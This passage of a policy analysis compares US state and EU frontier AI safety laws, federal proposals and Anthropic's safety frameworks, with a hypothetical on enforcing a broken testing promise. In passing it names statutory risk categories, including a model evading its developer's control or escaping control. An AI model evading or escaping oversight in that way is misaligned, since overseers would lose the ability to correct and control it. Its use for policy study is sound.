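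The same month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision. For any example Amodei gives, an official can ask when Anthropic made the decision, what it gave up, and whether a published rule required it.

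Crossing the threshold also triggers Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead. OpenAI is close enough that Anthropic could reasonably conclude it has no such lead, and then the promise would require no delay. Legislators could ask Anthropic to put that conclusion and its evidence in writing. They could also ask whether the answer would change under the next version of the policy, since UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering another update, this time to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models.

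## What remains of the distinction once the law requires a framework?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with much the same wording. Once all three laws apply, an official will learn almost nothing about one of these companies from the fact that it has a framework. The official will still be able to learn about the company from the commitments in its framework, because the laws let the company choose most of them.

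### How the practice became law

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose what they do, and Newsom signed it a year later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and concludes that the strictest American proposals failed, while modest ones that match industry practice became law.

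The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), explains why the legislature acted. It found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. New York's legislature adopted almost the same sentence. These findings are the most direct evidence that lawmakers regard frameworks as standard practice, at least at the major companies. The complaint about uneven reporting suggests they also saw differences between developers.

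New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In 2026 the state repealed that text and replaced it with a close copy of California's law. The new version also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In Illinois, the House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting law.

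### Who has to do what

California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definitions. All three set their threshold at 10^26 training operations and place most duties on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

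The laws concern the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

| Measure | Companies | What they must publish | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
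|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers; a few duties for smaller ones | A framework; any material change, with reasons, within 30 days; a report with each new model | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same | A new office in the state's financial regulator reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
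| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | An independent auditor; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" | For those that follow the Code of Practice, a framework, possibly redacted or summarised | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

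The European rules depend less on what a company has promised. The AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers of the most capable models to test them by state-of-the-art methods and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". A developer could follow a weak policy perfectly and still fail to meet that duty. The fines are also far larger. Under the limits in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

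The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the whole Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either.

A signature distinguishes companies less than it might seem, because the act also binds those that don't sign. Article 55 requires them to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". They also give up the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta, which didn't sign, may simply prefer to argue its own case.

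### One broken promise under California's law

A hypothetical case shows how much SB 53 changes. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue says in its framework that it won't release a model with dangerous biological abilities until an outside team has spent four weeks trying to get past the safeguards. A rival is about to launch a similar model, so the developer releases its own after two weeks of testing, and nobody is hurt.

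Before 2026, a developer that failed to follow its own safety framework would have faced embarrassment and perhaps a Federal Trade Commission case. Under SB 53, that failure is itself a violation, because large frontier developers must "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation was. The attorney general can sue even if no harm occurred.

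The attorney general would first have to find out about the violation. When the developer releases the model, it must publish a report that summarizes how far outside evaluators were involved. If the developer gives the true figure of two weeks, anyone can compare it with the framework. If it claims four weeks, it has probably committed another violation, since the law forbids materially false statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If it writes only that "external experts tested our safeguards", the attorney general might have to rely on an employee coming forward. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation.

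The company could also avoid breaking its rule by changing "four weeks" to "two weeks" the day before the launch. It would then have up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and by then the model might have been on sale for a month. Nothing in the statute forbids an amendment that a company makes purely to escape its own rule, though a court might object to one.

The $1 million fine is small. This developer earns that much in under five hours, and two extra weeks of sales could bring in far more. But the fine isn't the only deterrent, because a lawsuit would also do some damage to the company's reputation, particularly if it was trying to sell shares.

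A competitor whose framework promised "appropriate external testing" could have released its model after two days without violating that framework. SB 53 therefore punishes the company that made the more specific promise, which gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. New York's law has the same weakness, although it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail". From 2028, an auditor in Illinois with access to unredacted records should notice the missing two weeks. The European Commission could ask whether two weeks of testing was enough to control the risk, whatever the framework promised.

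### Why Anthropic has two documents

The incentive to avoid specific promises probably helps explain why Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If the voluntary policy were its only framework, Anthropic could be fined for breaking any promise in it.

Anthropic's own record shows why that would matter. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had not fully met the letter of the policy. One was the round of tests that finished three days late. It had also replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage arguably required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal.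 Under a law like SB 53, a prosecutor could have treated each one as a violation, and a sensible lawyer might have advised the company to commit to less or to disclose fewer of its lapses.

The two documents also have to cover different things. California requires a developer to describe its response to safety incidents and its thresholds for catastrophic risks, including the cyberattacks that the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out. Anthropic could have put everything in one document, but that would have mixed legal duties with goals it doesn't want to guarantee.

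The required framework and the voluntary policy are separate on paper, but the legal distinction between them is less clear. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description too. A court might have to decide whether a company can choose which of its policies counts as its framework. SB 53 also bans any misleading statement by a developer about how it manages catastrophic risk, so an executive who described the voluntary policy falsely could break the law.

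A legislator can compare the two documents to find promises that appear only in the voluntary one. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead is worth checking. If a promise is missing from the compliance document, the legislator could ask Anthropic to add it. A refusal wouldn't prove bad faith, because "clear lead" is hard to define and a company may reasonably fear a lawsuit over a judgement call. But agreeing would be better evidence of commitment than the voluntary promise, which the company can ignore without penalty, because it would be accepting a legal risk that its rivals had avoided.

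The same exercise works for OpenAI, which has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework. xAI instead renamed its existing framework and declared the framework compliant with Californian law. A larger share of xAI's promises may therefore be enforceable, though it promised less to begin with.

### Should companies write the standard?

The case for turning industry practice into law is partly that little else has passed. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of the RAISE Act had a similar requirement, which was also removed after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". A law that requires what most large companies already do attracts less resistance. It still forces latecomers to publish a framework and stops any covered company from quietly abandoning its own altogether.

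Other legislators can then build on a modest law. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois followed California's model but restored the audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a broader move from transparency to verification.

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It objects mainly that companies set their own obligations. It argues that under SB 53 a company could say, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company that has found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale doesn't have to reduce it. The group also objects that nobody routinely checks compliance and that the government has no emergency powers. The organisations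 that joined its letter to the Senate in September likewise wanted mandatory audits.

The "essentially nothing" example is a little unfair, since SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, and a company that wrote such a framework would invite ridicule and perhaps a lawsuit. But the group is right that the list sets no minimum for any subject. Each developer defines its own thresholds and could set them so that no model ever crosses one.

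The group preferred the RAISE Act as New York passed it in 2025, which required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York then replaced that version with the Californian approach. Supporters of modest laws can cite this as proof that a stronger rule wasn't politically achievable. Critics can reply that California's example gave the industry something weaker to ask for. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

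Companies helped shape the template. While states were debating these bills, Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework addressed to legislators. CSIS compared nine schemes and ranked this one and the Seoul pledge as the lightest. It also noted with surprise that Anthropic's proposal omits measures to secure model weights. A light proposal can still be sincere, because companies that differ in size and products have a fair reason to want flexibility. But legislators who copy industry practice should ask what the industry left out.

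Illinois has answered the complaint about checking better than the complaint about content. Its auditors must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make their fee depend on the result. They will examine whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. They don't have to judge whether its thresholds are sensible, so they could correctly certify that a developer had fully followed a poor framework.

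Legislators might still be wise to leave some numbers out of a statute, since the science is changing and a bad threshold could stay in law for years. They could instead require companies to take reasonable precautions and let an agency update the details, as Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends for federal law. New York has taken a small step in this direction by giving its new office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

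### The federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the main proposals differ on who could stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if there were "an imminent catastrophic risk".

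Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report on her changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws that are less strict. Illinois could then keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones. Obernolte hasn't accepted the changes.

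Senator Maria Cantwell's plan would go further than state or company policies by making release depend on an audit against federal standards. It would also require developers to report loss of control over autonomous agents, dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards. This reporting requirement should cover incidents like last summer's break-ins, which fell outside California's reporting rules. So far Cantwell has published only a policy framework, so the details would depend on the bill that follows.

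Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

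The draft asks for more outside review than Anthropic's voluntary policy guarantees, which fits the company's view that some safeguards make sense only if everyone has to adopt them. But the draft would limit the government's power to stop a model. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to suspend one, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from control. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so whether it raised standards in Illinois would depend on how its evaluators compared with that state's auditors.

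The November elections made stricter rules more likely, though they probably won't pass soon. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 votes most Senate bills require, and they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump's administration wants a light national law that overrides state laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

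Wiener, who wrote both California bills, has won a seat in the House. He now proposes independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them. States may act sooner than Congress, because Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments.

### What could still set companies apart

From 2027, Illinois must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with it, so officials will then have a list that doesn't depend on which companies signed a pledge. It won't include developers that fall below the thresholds or fail to register, and the law may be hard to enforce against a foreign company that releases an open-weight model. Having a framework will still distinguish companies that these laws don't cover, such as a smaller developer that publishes one voluntarily.

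For the companies on the list, the audit reports should become the best basis for comparison. Each report must describe material departures from the law's requirements and the company's explanation for them. These details matter because two developers could both have "substantially complied" even if one ran a single test late and the other repeatedly skipped steps. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, so officials should also compare how much each one redacts and how well it justifies doing so.

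Levi and colleagues suggest that developers do a trial audit before the law requires one in 2028, mainly so that they can fix problems early. A company that published its results in 2027, including any unfavorable findings, would give outsiders information that Illinois doesn't yet require from its rivals. The White House accord already commits six companies to hiring an auditor, but they can keep the results private.

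A legislator can also follow each company's published amendments over a year and count how many make a promise stricter, how many make it looser, and how many came just before a launch. The reasons for the changes matter, since a company may drop a test because it has found a better one.

Companies can also report more than the law requires. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many break-ins that injure nobody. California's annual summary of incidents will be anonymous, so legislators can't use it to compare developers. If a company promptly names the model, the victim and the failed safeguard after an incident it didn't have to report, legislators will learn more than they can from the summary.
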